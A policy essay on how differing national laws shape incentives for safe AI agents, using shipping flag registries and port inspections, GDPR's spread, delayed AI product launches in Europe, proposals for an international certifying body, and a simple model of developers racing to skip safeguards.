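Shipping has a long record of regulatory arbitrage. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Open registries accept ships with foreign owners, so shipowners can choose which country regulates them. The ten largest open registries hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, and Liberia alone has 18.1%, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships at the start of 2025, but only 562 of them flew the Greek flag, according to UN figures reported by To Vima.

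Ports can counteract leniency by the country where a ship is registered. Under the Paris MoU, an agreement among maritime authorities in Europe and Canada, inspectors board foreign ships and can detain them until the owner repairs serious faults. In 2025, 4.18% of inspections led to a detention, up from 4.03% in 2024, and authorities banned 19 ships from the region's ports (Paris MoU, 2026).

Inspection results also affect other ships with the same flag. The Paris MoU rates every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. Of the 69 flags in the current ratings, 40 are on the white list of good performers, 19 are on the grey list and ten are on the black list, according to Hansa. Inspectors use these lists to calculate each ship's risk profile, so an owner who chooses a badly rated flag can expect more attention in port.

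This pressure may have influenced Panama, one of the largest open registries, which is on the Paris grey list. Its officials found that ships over 15 years old in three categories accounted for more than 70% of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, according to Lloyd's List. Panama then introduced age limits. Its fleet shrank by 1.9%, while ISL reports that Liberia's and Malta's grew. Some owners may have switched registries to avoid the age limits, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts. But Panama was also removing ships linked to sanctions evasion, so the decline doesn't show how many left because of the limits.

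It is harder to tell how much inspections improve safety. Authorities in the Asia-Pacific region carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025 under a similar agreement, the Tokyo MoU, and found faults in 65% of them. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* cites a falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, as proof that the system works. This is weak proof because both rates would also fall if owners replaced old ships for commercial reasons, and there is no comparable region without inspections. Detention rates also don't represent the world's ships, because inspectors concentrate on ships they consider risky.

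Port inspectors also can't check ships that avoid strict ports. A "shadow fleet" now carries sanctioned oil, often under false or frequently changed flags. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is preparing voluntary guidance on ship registration, partly to combat fraud.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a port is a service the agent needs, such as a bank, an app store or a large online shop. A bank in a strict country could refuse payments from any agent that lacks an approved safeguard, wherever its developer is based. But agents are harder to inspect than ships. An inspector can see a missing fire door, while an agent's faults may appear only in rare situations, and its developer can replace the model the day after a test.

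### The spread of data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the usual example of the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude in a case study that it changed products in several countries outside the EU and influenced foreign laws. California adopted a similar law. China's 2021 law gives people GDPR-like protection against companies, though not against the state. India's data protection act borrows the EU's vocabulary even where its structure differs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

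This evidence supports the idea that strict rules can spread without a treaty, but it is less useful for judging how much of that spread the EU caused. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish governments that copied the EU from those that were responding to the same problem. California and China might have passed some privacy law anyway.

Similar laws can give companies different incentives. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) compares how the EU and the United Kingdom treated Meta's plans to train its AI. The two have broadly the same data-protection law, but British authorities quickly decided that the training could go ahead, while differing interpretations among EU member states caused delay. To know what it may do, a company therefore has to track how regulators interpret the law as well as what the statute says.

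The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, influenced laws in more than a dozen other countries, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, but it led to few significant lawsuits in the EU itself. If victims seldom sue, a developer expects little liability however many countries have the law, and so has little reason to pay for safeguards.

### AI products that reach Europe late or not at all

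*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization GovAI, has the best data on how AI companies respond to differing laws. It covers 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared the date each model became available in the United States with the dates in the EU and the United Kingdom, and used public sources to judge why any model was late or missing.

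| Measure | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases late or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |

GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model, though the EU could not enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the data end. Delays have become less common, and none of the models the companies released publicly in the first five months of 2026 was late in either market.

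These figures suggest that companies seldom abandon a large, strict market. They more often enter it late, which the numerical example did not allow for. But attributing these decisions to regulation is tentative, because companies don't always explain them and may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready.

AI agents seem to face more obstacles in Europe than the models they run on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Google extended Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a customer's browser and saved passwords, to more than 160 countries in July. Google excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria without giving a reason. In December, it opened the feature, now called Gemini Tasks, in 184 more markets. Simons (2026) suggested in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that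 privacy rules had delayed the European launch, and quoted a Google executive who hoped to add Europe next.

In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant would be available in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, would force Apple to let rival assistants read private data and control other apps without adequate protection. The European Commission did not accept Apple's proposal to introduce an intermediary system over 18 months. Newsday reported that a Commission spokesman called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" and said that nothing in the act prohibited the launch. In October, Apple also withheld a new device, the HomeView, from the EU. It is the first hardware that the dispute has affected, according to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with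 Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026).

Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, so its account of the risk warrants some caution. Still, the dispute shows that strict rules don't always promote safety. A law that opens phones to more agents could help competition but also make some attacks easier.

When a company can't separate its users by nationality, one government's order can determine what customers in every country can use. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls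 on 30 June.

None of these companies responded by offering a stricter version of its product worldwide. That does not refute the Brussels effect, because when a company quietly applies an EU safeguard everywhere, GovAI has no delay to count and journalists have little to report. The cases also mainly concern privacy, competition and national security. There is still very little evidence on how developers respond when countries require different safeguards against an agent's mistakes.

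### Central institutions and certified countries

Cihon and colleagues consider whether one international body or many should govern AI. They use "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of international institutions, which is a different problem from a patchwork of national laws, although the two often occur together. Separate institutions can work against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging the use of chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on a correction.

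A central body could prevent such conflicts and would burden small states less, since their diplomats would have fewer meetings. Cihon and colleagues also see serious drawbacks. Negotiations slow as more states join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. A central body may also adapt badly to new technology, and its failure could discourage better attempts.

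States can also exploit differences between institutions by taking an issue to whichever one is likely to favor them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums and obtained a treaty banning the weapons. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralization itself, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. Their historical examples make this plausible but can't show how often central bodies succeed or fail.

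Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, after checking that each had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to license and inspect developers, so governments would not have to reveal their companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. One version of the standards would require licenses for companies that train large models, for the models themselves and for large data centers.

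Participating countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. Other industries have precedents for this. China's aviation law, for example, recognizes foreign aircraft and crew certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet the minimum standards of the UN's aviation agency.

The most original part of the proposal concerns enforcement. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement is costly, so each member may wait for another to act. The stronger version of the proposal would require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before receiving a certificate. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and members would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

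Certification would make a small, lenient country less attractive to a shopping-agent developer that wants to sell in large markets. It would also need less harmonization than a common liability law, because countries could meet the standards in different ways. Trager and colleagues argue that the organization would not need special treaty powers, since each country would restrict trade under its own law.

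The proposal still faces large obstacles. Border officials can stop a ship more easily than a software download, and Trager and colleagues concede that governments would have to develop trade controls further to cover software. Exclusion is a serious threat only if the certified markets are more valuable than the rest, so it would be weak if the United States or China stayed out. Trager and colleagues also warn that the stronger version could unravel if a few key markets left. Their timetable is optimistic, since they want governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit.

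### When developers race each other

Some models examine how developers compete rather than where they locate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites one by Han and co-authors in which developers must spend resources to take precautions, while those that skip them develop faster. A simple example with two developers shows why this can produce a race even if both would prefer to be careful.

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 million. If both install a safeguard that costs $5 million, each has an even chance of winning and can expect to make $45 million. If only one skips the safeguard, its chance of winning rises to 80%. After subtracting $10 million in expected liability, it can expect to make $70 million, while its rival can expect $15 million. Each developer therefore does better by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does. But if both skip it, their chances are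 even again and each can expect to make only $40 million.

A country that binds only its own developer would put that developer at a disadvantage without making the other one safer. But countries that together form a large market can bind both developers without the agreement of either one's home state. If countries with 70% of the customers admit only agents with the safeguard, a developer without it can compete for at most $30 million, less than the $45 million it could expect if both were careful.

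The outcome depends heavily on how much the safeguard delays a developer. If skipping it raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 54%, a developer would make $44 million on average by skipping it and $45 million by keeping it, so both developers would stay careful without any new rule. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the delay when they argue against regulation, so independent measurements of it would be more useful than further models.

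### Which incentives need a common law

| Incentive for a safer agent | What it depends on | Effect of differing national laws |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding compensation payments | Courts that award damages and can collect them | The developer ignores damage in countries where it won't have to pay |
| Keeping access to a large market | The size of the market and the quality of its inspections | Often works without a common law, but the developer may split the product, delay it or leave |
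| Lower insurance premiums | Liability for the insurer to cover, and data on past losses | Premiums reflect only the countries that impose liability |
| A good reputation | Customers who hear about failures and can change suppliers | Works across borders, but protects outsiders poorly |

Compensation depends most on countries having the same laws, or at least being willing to enforce each other's court judgments. Safety tests depend least on shared laws, because one large market can require them as a condition of entry. This is fortunate, because the EU, the United States and China are unlikely to share binding tests by 2035.

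Insurance can't make up for missing liability. In the example with three strict countries of average size, an insurer would expect to pay $3 million a year for an agent that causes $10 million of damage, and would base the premium on the $3 million. The insurer could still help the developer use information better. Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026), a notice from a marine insurer, tells shipowners which faults inspectors find most often. An insurer of AI agents could similarly tell developers which mistaken orders are most common, and could eventually charge less for agents with spending limits.

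Reputation best protects buyers who choose agents often and talk to one another. The pump maker invoiced for 20,000 bearings can switch to another agent supplier and warn other firms, so its current supplier has a reason to prevent such orders wherever the two companies are. But the bearing manufacturer's regular customer, whose production line stopped because the manufacturer was busy with the order, never chose the agent and has no business to take away from the agent's supplier. If that customer is in a third country, its protection depends on whether a court there would hold the agent's supplier liable and whether the customer could collect the money abroad.
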